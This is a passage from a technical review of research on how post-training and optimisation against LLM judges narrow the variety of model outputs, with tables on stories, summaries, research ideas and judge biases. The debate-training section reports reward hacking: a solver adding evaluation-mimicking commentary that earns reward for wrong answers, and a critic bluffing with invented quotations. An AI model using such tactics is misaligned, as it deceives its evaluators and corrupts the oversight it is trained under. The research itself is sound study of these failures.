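Averaged over all tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during imitation and another 4% during preference tuning, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. The Instruct line lost 38%, 23% and 5% in the same three stages. The two lines ended with similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%, while the RL-Zero models kept 93%.

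The next table gives the results for stories. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each model's stories with the base model's.

| Checkpoint | Variety in wording (EAD) | Mean distance in meaning | Vendi score | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after imitation | 0.73 | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after preference tuning | 0.83 | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
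| Think, finished | 0.80 | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after imitation | 0.72 | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 0.80 | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.79 | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.29–0.40 | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

The rise in wording diversity and the fall in meaning diversity mostly happened at the same stage, imitation. Part of the rise may come from reduced repetition. Base models often repeat themselves when they write at length, especially at the fairly low temperature of 0.6 used here, and repetition lowers the wording score. Training that stops the repetition would raise the score without adding new plots.

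Imitation also accounts for most of the loss. It produced 88% of the total fall in distance in the Think line and 78% in the Instruct line. Preference tuning added 10% and 15%, and reinforcement learning added the small remainder. Most of the improvement in quality also came by the end of imitation, although win rates this close to 100% can't show how much the later stages added. A direct comparison between the imitation checkpoint and the finished model would measure that better.

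Karouzos and colleagues describe the rewards in the reinforcement learning stage as verifiable, and none came from comparing stories. They attribute the RL-Zero models' roughly even record against the base model to the lack of any reward for creative writing. These results show that reinforcement learning can leave the variety of stories almost unchanged when its rewards concern other tasks, but they can't be used to predict what happens when a judge picks the better story.

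Outside fiction, there is an exception even to this. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's distance in meaning between outputs, while their Vendi scores fell only from 2.2 to 2.0 or 2.1. The models may have stopped producing one large group of outputs, perhaps junk, that had little in common with the rest. Checking this would require reading the outputs.

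The large loss of diversity at the imitation stage matters for contest training, which often uses the imitation model as both its starting point and its reference model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this loss to supervised examples that are much more uniform than the text a base model learned from, and reports that the problem worsens with scale. If a story model already produces mostly two or three plots before contest training begins, a KL penalty helps keep it close to them. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing imitation data from several models with different training, though broader data in the Instruct line only delayed the loss.

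Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning that precedes Think's answers reduced their variety, by forcing it to answer without any. On most tasks, variety in the final answers did not recover. Stories were a partial exception. The mean distance between them rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's, while the win rate fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. They suggest that planning may impose a narrative template.

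### Preference tuning on news summaries

Preference tuning had a much larger effect on the Instruct line's summaries than on the stories, where it looks fairly harmless. The next table shows the change over that stage. The win rates are against reference summaries, with GPT-4.1 mini again as the judge.

| Summarization task | Distance before | Distance after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
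| XSum (news) | 0.282 | 0.083 | 52.0% | 94.4% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.223 | 0.075 | 20.0% | 95.4% |
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.268 | 0.202 | 72.2% | 70.4% |

On the two news tasks, the outputs lost about two thirds or more of their remaining variety while their judged quality rose greatly. This looks worthwhile, since few people need sixteen different summaries of one article. On Reddit posts, the model lost a quarter of its variety without improving its win rate.

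The Think line, tuned on a similar set of preferences, lost much less at this stage. On XSum its distance fell only from 0.090 to 0.064, because imitation had already made its summaries nearly identical. The measured effect of preference tuning can therefore depend on how much variety remains when it starts, and an evaluator who tested it only on the Think line might conclude that it hardly affects variety.

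In this study, the Instruct line's preference stage comes closest to training on a judge's verdicts. It still differs from a contest because GPT judged a stored set of answers, so the model could not discover new kinds of text that GPT would rate even higher. Some of the preference pairs also came from sources without GPT verdicts, and Karouzos and colleagues did not test the sources separately.

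### Even pacing and a single style

Distances between whole stories reveal little about what the stories have in common. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked for common features in stories written by the larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing website. They cut each story off at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its length, had four checkpoints of the model write five continuations each, and compared these with what the human author had written.

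To measure pacing, they calculated how much each sentence differs in meaning from the one before, then divided the standard deviation of these differences by their mean. A story that dwells on a kitchen for a page and then jumps to a funeral scores higher than one that shifts by the same amount with each sentence. They also measured how much style varied from story to story, using embeddings designed to ignore content. The table gives both measures for continuations of the *New Yorker* stories.

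| | Human | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of pacing | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers' style. Li and colleagues describe the model as writing in too many directions at once, so some of the later drop in variation was probably an improvement. But preference tuning left the model with about half the human variation. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, changed little, as it had for stories in the smaller Olmo 3.

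The across-story figures compare one model with many human authors, and a single writer would probably vary less than a group. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the model's five continuations of the same opening. Their variation in style was 0.83 of the base model's after supervised tuning, and between 0.37 and 0.43 of it after preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

In this experiment, most of the within-prompt loss came after supervised tuning, whereas for the smaller Olmo 3 most of it came during supervised tuning. The two studies used different models, and one measured style while the other measured meaning. An opening that runs to half a story also fixes much of the plot, which leaves style as one of the main things that can vary. The difference between the supervised and preference-tuned checkpoints is some of the better evidence that preference tuning narrows fiction,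 because both received the same instructions in the same format. The drop from the base model deserves less weight. That model received only the opening, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of a different prompt.

The continuations also lost emotional intensity. A classifier labeled each sentence by its main emotion. In the human endings of the *New Yorker* stories, about 20% of sentences expressed conflict and 29% were neutral. The base model's endings had more conflict (47%) and fewer neutral sentences (13%), while the finished model's endings had less conflict (7.5%) and more neutral sentences (45%). Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after supervised tuning.

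Other model families moved in the same direction as OLMo, but not as far. Sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41% of human-written text and about 20% of the finished OLMo's. In the tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that Li and colleagues tested, they made up 38.9%, 35.3% and 32.8%, down from 55–68% in the base versions. Tuning brought Qwen close to the human figure, so a loss of intensity during tuning doesn't always make stories blander than human ones.

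The stories came from three sources, which makes it possible to test whether the model's style varies with the prompt. On a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of styles, human stories from the most different pair of sources scored 0.61, while the finished model's continuations of openings from the same sources scored at most 0.01. The model wrote in nearly the same style whether the opening came from *The New Yorker* or from a website that publishes any story submitted to it.

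Li and colleagues argue that tuning does more than a good editor's work of cutting melodrama and smoothing erratic prose. Their reasons are that the finished model is further from human levels of emotion than the base model was, and that it moves furthest from *The New Yorker*, whose stories had already been professionally edited. Their figures don't support the first reason. The base model's share of conflict was 27 points above the human share and the finished model's was 12.5 points below it, while both were 16 points off on neutral sentences. The second reason is stronger. The finished model's share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell about 21 points short of the human share for *The New Yorker*, compared with about 7 points for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar. Neither reason settles whether the result is worse to read, because Li and colleagues didn't ask any readers. They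 also make no claim about whether preferences, example answers or something else caused the change.

### Openings and emotional arcs

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tracks two patterns that are closer to the templates that matter in a writing contest, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. According to the paper, developers had tested those methods with measures of wording and embeddings, which can miss such patterns.

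Suppose a training method rewards the generator for distance between embeddings, and the generator writes eight stories about a late letter. The stories are set in eight countries, and the recipients include a miner, a nun and a retired pilot. The stories' embeddings differ, so the method rewards the generator, even though all eight stories open with the weather and move from regret to peace.

The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that preference data contain implicit signals, which the model exploits and training amplifies. Annotators don't set out to reward a particular story arc, but if stories that end in peace win slightly more often for any reason, the reward model can learn that preference. Reinforcement learning can then magnify it, as it did the 60% preference for forgiveness in the earlier calculation. This would make the narrowing a form of reward hacking, because the arc earns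 reward that nobody intended. The explanation fits the theory well, but confirming it would require showing that the reward model scores the favored arc higher in stories that are otherwise alike.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. According to the summary by Karouzos and colleagues, preference-tuned models are more diverse by this measure. Their wording and syntax were less varied, the reverse of what happened to Olmo 3's stories, so variety in wording evidently doesn't change in a consistent direction.

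Effective diversity can improve even as acceptable stories repeat templates more often. For example, a base model might write four acceptable stories out of sixteen, each from a different template, while the tuned model writes sixteen acceptable stories from six templates. A user who requests sixteen stories gets more usable templates from the tuned model, but four of its stories drawn at random will contain only a little over three templates on average, compared with four for the base model. A product team may care most about usable templates per request, but that number can rise even as training narrows the writing.

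### Tactics that spread through debate training

Some of the most direct evidence on arguments comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model to solve mathematics problems and critique the solutions. They measured accuracy and read the outputs for recurring tactics, but didn't measure diversity itself. The trained model was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

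The experiment compared a debate between Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, with a baseline in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. A third version replaced the judge with an answer key to estimate the best achievable result. At their peaks, the baseline solved 72.6% of held-out problems, debate 74.7%, and training with the answer key 77.3%. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer-key version.

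After the peak, Alice's accuracy in the baseline fell while her reward kept rising, whereas under debate her accuracy stayed near its best level. This difference matters on tasks without an answer key, because nobody can tell from the reward when to stop training.

The most uniform behavior appeared in the baseline, where no critic could object. Alice began to add commentary that imitated part of the evaluation and contributed nothing to the mathematics. Like several of her other tactics, it was associated with high rewards for wrong answers. About 90% of her outputs contained it 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. A tactic that appears regardless of the problem is a template in the across-prompt sense, even if the solutions containing it use different methods. Once every solution contains the tactic, it no longer gives any solution an advantage, but it can persist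 because the judge doesn't penalize it.

Over the baseline run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its weights never changed. Fixing the weights therefore does not guarantee a fixed standard, because the text being judged can affect how thorough the evaluation is.

With Bob present, Alice did not develop the same tactics, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Bob's arguments narrowed instead. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He settled on two main kinds of objection. He identified skipped steps or unjustified claims, which often persuaded the judge, and he quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

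Kenton and colleagues told Bob in some runs to confirm correct solutions and in others to present the strongest case against every solution, but he learned the same behavior from both instructions. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, her solutions still became indistinguishable from those of the ordinary version after enough training. A shared reward will probably override at least some of the variety in argument that comes from starting with different prompts.

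Changing the judge altered the arguments. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from Alice's solution. The task and the trained model were the same, so the judge's weaknesses probably influenced which kind of argument became dominant.

They also looked for signs of cycling, which the theory of cyclic preferences allows, by matching each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and Alice after about 40%, with no clear cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

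In a version without Bob, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions side by side and chose one. This led to faster reward hacking than judging each solution alone, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. The result might differ for stories, since they have no final answer and a judge of stories is supposed to consider presentation.

### Better accuracy with fewer arguments

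Debate improved accuracy even though Bob ended up using only a few arguments. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose Bob responds to every solution by saying that a key step lacks justification, and the judge accepts this complaint against 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones. Alice then earns an average reward of 0.8 for a right solution and 0.2 for a wrong one, so she has a strong incentive to be right even though Bob never varies his argument.

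The reward depends on whether the complaint succeeds more often when it is true. If Bob learned to phrase it so well that the judge accepted it half the time whether or not it was true, Alice would earn 0.5 for any solution and would have no reason to solve the problem correctly. Bob's critiques would be as uniform as before. An evaluator therefore can't determine whether a debate still works by counting the kinds of argument in it, or infer from high accuracy how many kinds remain.

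Alice's methods could narrow in the same way. Kenton and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key, so Alice would not be penalized for solving every geometry problem with coordinates.

This narrowing is acceptable when readers only want the answer. But an essay on whether to ban a pesticide has no final answer to check, and much of its value to readers is in the argument. A generator that always argues from the cost to farmers might win nine debates out of ten, but none of its readers would see the argument based on what is still unknown about the pesticide's effects.

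## Testing whether the judge is the cause

A generator's output can become less diverse during training against a judge without the judge being the cause. The generator might have settled on the same stories under any reward, or it might have started with only a few plots. In either case, retraining with a different judge would produce the same narrow set of stories.

### Rival explanations

Each explanation makes a different prediction about which templates survive and what would change the result.

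| Explanation | Templates that should survive | What should change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training data | Those common in the imitation or preference data | Broader data before reinforcement learning |
| The starting model's habits | Those it already writes most often, under almost any reward | A different starting model |
| Reward maximization of any kind | Whichever earn most, even by a small margin | A noisier reward or a stronger KL penalty |
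| Easy options | Those the generator seldom gets wrong, even if others are better at their best | A generator that can carry out harder ideas |
| The judge's taste | Those the judge prefers to equally good alternatives | A different judge |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Training data shape the starting model's habits, and reward maximization can turn any judge's slight preference into a dominant template. It is therefore more useful to ask whether changing only the judge would have left the model with different templates, or more of them.

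The data explanation is the easiest to check because it predicts that diversity will fall before training with rewards begins, like the drop that imitation caused in Olmo 3. Testing the other explanations requires training runs with different rewards.

### Narrowing with no judge of taste

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of research ideas on the results of real experiments. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model read the code for training a small language model and proposed an improvement. A second model turned the proposal into code, and a cluster of GPUs ran it for 25 minutes. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the small model predicts unseen text. A proposal whose code failed received a reward of 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared 128 proposals for the same prompt at a time.

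At the start, 51 of the 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas. One replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of rescaling the signals inside a network, and the other averages the network's weights over recent checkpoints. After 68 rounds of training, 119 of the 128 used one of the two.

The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. In a second environment, the task was to improve GRPO itself, and the reward was a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems. The average there rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best result again did not improve.

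Si and colleagues suggest that simple ideas won because complicated ones often crashed. Early in training, proposals written after the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those written after the shortest, and the model's reasoning soon became much shorter. They hypothesize that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which crashed more often.

The reward formula makes the judge a plausible cause of the lost diversity. The unmodified code reached a loss of 3.255, which would give a reward of 0.307. In a separate evolutionary search with stronger models, the best idea reached 3.141, which would give 0.318. A breakthrough would therefore add 0.011 to the reward of a harmless change, while a crash would lose the full 0.307. To match the harmless change's average reward, the breakthrough would have to run successfully at least 96.5% as often. The rise in average reward could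 come entirely from fewer crashes. If every working proposal only matched the unmodified code, the average rewards would correspond to success rates of 63% at the start and 80% at the end.

In the second environment, the unmodified code scored 48.0% and the best idea from the search scored 69.4%, so a bold idea would break even if it succeeded 69% as often as a safe one. If crashes drive the narrowing, a generator should keep more of its bold ideas in this environment than in the first. Counting the bold ideas that survive in each would test this.

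Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the second environment, stopping the runs early. Adding earlier results to the prompt brought no clear gain. A length bonus kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for sharing words with the previous round's ideas held similarity steady. The experimental reward generally rose under this penalty, though not markedly faster than before. The penalty measured overlap only in wording, not in methods.

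The experiment shows that output can narrow without the influence of a judge's taste. The starting model's habits may also have contributed, since the two winning ideas already made up 40% of proposals. The reward also favored ideas that the coding model could implement. In a separate test on the second environment, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. Changing the coding model might therefore change which ideas survive, as changing a judge might.

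Something similar can happen in fiction. Suppose a model's forgiveness stories beat the human story 60% of the time. Half of its farces are superb and always win, while the other half fall flat and always lose. If any win gets a reward of 1 and a loss gets 0, forgiveness stories average 0.6 and farces 0.5, so training favors forgiveness even though the judge always picks a superb farce over the human story. To test whether the judge's taste is the cause, one can show it competent farces, written by people if necessary, and check whether they win as often as competent forgiveness stories.

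### A verifier trained on measured results

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained idea generators on the histories of software projects. They first trained the generators to imitate changes that had worked, then used GRPO to reward them with scores from a verifier, a model trained on past successes and failures to predict whether a change would help. The verifier scores one idea at a time, as a pointwise judge does, but it learned from measured results instead of opinions about quality.

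The public test used records from a contest in which people competed to speed up the training of a small language model. A 0.5-billion-parameter generator proposed eight changes for each of 28 held-out prompts. Each change belonged to one of five method families: system code, optimizer, architecture, attention or loss function.

GRPO raised the verifier's scores on new prompts from the contest track used for training, but the average score fell slightly on prompts from another track. Measures of wording changed by only 2–8%, while the share of ideas from the generator's most common family rose much more. The next table also includes the remedy, SPOD, which Zou and colleagues built up in three steps. It counts an idea as correct if the idea belongs to the same family as a change that contestants made at that point.

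| Training | Share of the most common family | Families among eight ideas | Top-ranked idea in a correct family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.5% | 3.68 | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 62.1% | 3.00 | 21.7% |
| GRPO with family labels | 64.3% | 3.00 | 21.7% |
| Labels and reward correction | 38.8% | 3.75 | 39.1% |
| Full SPOD | 33.5% | 3.79 | 43.5% |

The percentages in the last column are less precise than they look because only 23 prompts had usable labels. Those for imitation, GRPO and full SPOD correspond to 9, 5 and 10 correct families.

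Zou and colleagues tested two of the rival explanations. When they balanced the training examples across families, the narrowing remained largely unchanged, which counts against uneven data as the main cause. Then they added random noise to the verifier's scores and kept everything else the same. They measured the accuracy of each version of the verifier by how often it ranked two past changes in order of their real gains. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

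| Verifier accuracy | Final share of the most common family |
|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

A more accurate verifier produced more narrowing, so the generator's exploitation of random errors was not the cause. GRPO responds to differences in average reward between families, and noise obscures those differences. Using a more accurate judge may therefore make narrowing worse if its accurate verdicts consistently favor one family.

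With the nearly random verifier, the share still rose 7.6 points from its level after imitation, about a third of the 21-point rise with the most accurate verifier. The remaining signal may have caused this rise, or the share may drift upward whatever the verdicts are. Testing a verifier with no signal would help separate these possibilities. All three versions of the verifier also had the same underlying preferences, so the experiment varied the strength of those preferences but not which family they favored.

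SPOD tests the role of reward differences between families more directly. Each idea carries a family label $c$. From a reference set, one calculates $\varphi(c)$, the number of standard deviations by which a family's average reward exceeds the average across families. If $s(G)$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the current group, the corrected reward is

$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i - \beta\, s(G)\, \varphi(c_i)$$

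Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and $s(G) = 0.2$, an idea from a family 1.5 standard deviations above average loses 0.3 from its reward. The best idea from each family in the group is exempt and keeps its original reward.

Labels alone did not reduce narrowing, but subtracting the family advantage reduced the largest share from 64.3% to 38.8%. This is good evidence that reward differences between families caused most of the concentration in this setting.

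The correction can overshoot, however. Before the exemption for the best ideas, Zou and colleagues show that it multiplies the reward gap between families by about

$$1 - \frac{\beta\, s(G)}{\sigma_\mu}$$

where $\sigma_\mu$ is the standard deviation of the families' average rewards. They expect this factor to lie between 0 and 1 under standard settings. But if rewards within a group vary more than family averages do, as they may when families contain both good and bad ideas, $\beta = 1$ makes the factor negative. Training then favors families that usually score worse. Anyone who adopts the method should compare the two standard deviations first.

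The amount of narrowing also depended on the task. In data from an industrial recommender system, GRPO raised the most common family's share from 42.0% to 50.0%. On proposals for speeding up the Rust compiler, it raised the share only from 23.3% to 26.2%. SPOD lowered the share to 34.1% on the recommender data and 20.1% on the compiler proposals. In live tests on the recommender system, at least one of the top three ideas worked for 83% of prompts with SPOD and 79% without it.

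### A writer rewarded for its own confidence

A reward can also come from the starting model alone, with no judge reading the text during training. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, fine-tuned models on high-quality writing and then rewarded them for text to which the fine-tuned version assigned a high probability.

Without a penalty, the best strategy under this reward is to pick the most probable next word every time. A KL penalty toward the same fine-tuned model softens the effect but doesn't change its direction. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole text, the formula for the optimum becomes

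$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose one story starts out 20 times as likely as another. Equal rewards would keep the ratio at 20, but the confidence reward would raise it to 8,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. (Wang and colleagues average the log-probability over the length of the text, which changes the exponent.)

A model trained on its own confidence reportedly drifted toward common, formulaic text with less variety, a problem called triviality bias. Its benchmark scores still rose. On literature and arts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 63.1 after fine-tuning and 64.6 after training on its own confidence, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the evaluator. A rise in judged quality alongside a loss of variety therefore doesn't prove that training against a judge caused either.

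The correction adds a bonus for words that fine-tuning had made more probable, since these words characterize good writing and not just text in general. The bonus shrinks for words that are already nearly certain. With it, the literature score rose to 67.8, and the entropy of the model's next-word predictions fell more slowly. Checking whether more templates survived would require labeled stories.

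### Do judges like predictable writing?

The judge is usually a language model trained similarly to the generator, so it may reward habits the generator already has. If so, it will be hard to separate the judge's influence from the starting model's.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their stages of training. The model from each stage wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured a story's predictability by calculating the probability a language model gave to each successive word.

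Both families wrote more predictable stories after training. Surprisal per token, measured by a base model from the other family, fell by 7.0–9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr. Their judgments of which story was better barely shifted toward predictable stories. With length held fixed, OLMo-2's base version gave the more predictable story of an average pair an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points, and the finished version gave it about 2.8. Zephyr slightly favored the less predictable story, and more so after training.

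The experiment used only ten prompts, so the estimates are rough. The data are compatible with a shift toward predictable writing, beyond the base judge's own preference, of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the widest pairs. Each pair also came from two different stages of training, which makes it hard to separate a preference for predictability from a preference for the style of a particular stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore claim only that they did not detect the predicted shift. No judge evaluated stories from its own model family, so the results don't show whether judges favor closely related models.

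A bias this small can still matter in training, so a test that rules out only large biases doesn't establish that a judge is safe to optimize against. If one of ten equally common templates won 52.8% of its matches against the others, its share would rise from 10% to 31% at the KL-penalized optimum with $\beta = 0.02$. If it won 55%, its share would rise to 58%.

Other biases were much stronger. Training made OLMo-2 favor shorter stories and Zephyr favor longer ones when judging which story was better. After training, doubling a story's length lowered its chance of winning by about 11 percentage points with OLMo-2 and raised it by about 12 with Zephyr. Writers trained against these two judges would probably drift in opposite directions on length, even from the same starting point.

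The wording of the judge's question also affected its choices. When asked which story was "more creative", the supervised-tuned version of Zephyr preferred a copy of a story with its words in random order to the original 87% of the time, and the other trained versions mostly picked whichever text came first. When asked which was "better", every version passed the same check. Testing a question on a few dozen scrambled stories before a run begins can show whether it is useless.

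### What agreement with readers can and can't show

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, counting the story with clearly more upvotes as the one readers preferred. To remove obvious biases, it required the winner to be the later post, so that it hadn't had longer to collect votes, and balanced the pairs for length.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the best off-the-shelf judge and agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Small open models agreed 56–60% of the time, and reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs did so 78% of the time. These figures are for judges from 2025, so newer models may do better.

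A judge that is accurate on human-written stories may be less accurate during training. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, then used one of the reward models with 78% accuracy to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. When 46 crowd-workers compared these pairs, they chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. The stories a judge compares during training all come from one generator and may be even more alike than these.

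A judge's rate of agreement with readers is also little help in predicting narrowing, which depends on the direction of the judge's errors. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each containing a forgiveness story and a story of another kind, and readers prefer the forgiveness story in 500 of them. Two judges agree with readers on 730 pairs each. The first makes 135 errors in each direction, so it picks forgiveness 500 times and gives it no advantage. The second wrongly picks forgiveness 235 times and wrongly rejects it 35 times, so it picks forgiveness 700 times. Only the second would push a generator toward forgiveness. An evaluator should therefore break the errors down by template.

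A judge that agreed perfectly with readers would not guarantee variety either. Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor. If most readers slightly prefer twists, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice will favor twists every time, and a generator trained against it may end every story with one.

### An experiment that isolates the judge

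The most direct test trains copies of one generator in four arms that differ only in the reward. Every copy starts from the same checkpoint, so all of them share the same earlier training data and habits. The prompts, number of samples, KL penalty and number of updates also stay the same.

The main arm of the experiment uses the suspected judge. A second arm uses another fixed judge, which should come from a different developer and have measurably different preferences. Before training, both judges should compare the starting model's stories, grouped by template. If both rank the forgiveness template first and the farce template last, swapping the judges will test little, because they may share the same errors.

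In the third arm, the original judge evaluates every story, but the training code shuffles its verdicts within each group before the update. If two of eight stories win, two randomly chosen stories get the reward. Each group's rewards keep the same mean and standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as before, but they no longer depend on which stories won.

Training on shuffled verdicts still changes the generator. It can amplify chance differences, as it may have done in the runs with 1s and 2s. GRPO's clipping rule can also treat common and rare words differently. If the rule stops rewarding increases in a word's probability beyond 20%, it limits a word with probability 0.01 but not one with probability 0.9, which can rise by at most 11%. The shuffled arm measures how much variety the generator loses from such effects alone.

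The fourth arm uses a reward without a judge. For research ideas, the reward could come from running an experiment. For stories, a program could check whether the text includes several required words and stays within a length limit. The starting model should meet these conditions about as often in every template, or the reward will itself favor some templates. The task should also be about as hard as winning the judge's approval. If it is much easier, every story will soon pass, and the generator will stay varied only because training no longer changes it.

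Arms trained for the same number of updates can change by different amounts, so the evaluator should record each arm's KL divergence from the starting model and how many groups produced a nonzero advantage. Comparing checkpoints with similar KL divergence, as well as those at the same step, helps to show whether an arm's outputs stayed varied only because its model changed less. The shuffled arm may never change as much as the others.

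### Do the surviving templates change with the judge?

Measuring only how much the output narrows isn't enough to tell whether the judge is the cause. Two runs with different judges might both go from ten templates to one, but one could end up with only forgiveness stories and the other with only farces. A separate model, checked against human labels, should therefore sort the final stories from every run by template.

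The evaluator can measure the distance between two runs as half the sum of the absolute differences between their template shares. Suppose a run against the first judge ends with 80% forgiveness stories, 10% farces and 10% ghost stories, and a run against the second ends with 20%, 70% and 10%. The distance is 0.6. If another run against the first judge ends with 70%, 20% and 10%, it is only 0.1 from the first run. The judge matters if runs with different judges are much further apart than runs with the same judge.

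Testing whether the judge causes the loss of diversity requires repeated runs with each judge. With three random seeds per judge, there are only ten ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation between the judges could arise by chance one time in ten. Using four seeds per judge raises the number of possible divisions to 35 and reduces that chance to about 3%.

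A stronger test is to predict, before training starts, which templates will spread. The formula for the optimum implies that the templates the judge favored most at the start should grow most in share. For each arm, the evaluator can plot the logarithm of the ratio of each template's final share to its initial share against its win rate under each judge before training. If taste is the cause, the first judge's win rates should predict the first arm better than the second, and the second judge's should predict the second arm better than the first. This comparison also uses templates that shrank without disappearing.

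The table shows how to read the most likely results.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Each judge leaves different templates, as its early win rates predicted, and the shuffled arm stays varied | The judge's preferences select the survivors |
| Both judges leave the same templates, and the other two arms stay varied | The judges share a taste, or the generator writes those templates more reliably |
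| Only the suspected judge's arm narrows, and the second judge's arm has moved as far from the start | The problem is specific to that judge or its instructions |
| Both judges and the non-judge reward cause narrowing, but shuffled verdicts do not | Reward maximization supplies the pressure, and the survivors show whether each reward sets a different direction |
| All arms narrow to the starting model's most common templates | Starting habits and the training procedure dominate |
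| Shuffled runs narrow to different templates with different seeds | Chance differences grow during training, so a single run can't identify a cause |
| No arm narrows | The loss came before reinforcement learning, or the run was too short or its penalty too strong |

If training against either judge produces the same templates, the judges may share a preference for them, or the generator may find them easier to write well. A test with matched stories can separate these explanations. Skilled writers produce a forgiveness story and a farce of similar length for each of several dozen prompts, and readers who don't know the purpose confirm that the two are equally good. Both judges then compare each pair in both orders. If the forgiveness stories win well over half the time, the judges prefer them. If the two kinds win equally often, the generator probably writes weak farces, and a new judge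 won't help.

The readers' check is essential because stories meant to be equally good may not be. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed in predictability, either by having a model write at a higher temperature or by selecting from its ordinary output. In a blind reading of eight pairs, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories, so a judge would have been right to reject those three.

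## Rewarding difference as well as quality

To keep templates that the judge slightly disfavors, a designer can reward outputs for differing from the rest of their group or change the target distribution for training. The designer can also make the generator sample more varied outputs, or compare each output only with others of its kind.

The five training methods described below used rewards from reward models that score each output numerically or from programs that check answers, not from a judge that picks winners. Language-model judges were used only in some of the evaluations, so applying these methods to a judged contest involves some guesswork.

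### A bonus for differing from the group

Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING) multiplies each output's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the rest of its group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built it on GRPO. They trained a classifier on human annotations to decide whether two answers to the same prompt are equivalent in meaning, and equivalent answers form a cluster. In a group of $n$ outputs, the diversity of output $i$ is the share of the others that fall outside its cluster:

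$$D_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the classifier labels the two outputs as different and 0 if it labels them as equivalent. The reward is the quality score times $D_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 before multiplying. DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group of eight stories contains six near-copies of the forgiveness story, a competent farce and a garbled ghost story. The table uses invented scores and unadjusted shares. Each advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward.

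| Story | Score | Advantage before | Share of others that differ | Reward with bonus | Advantage after |
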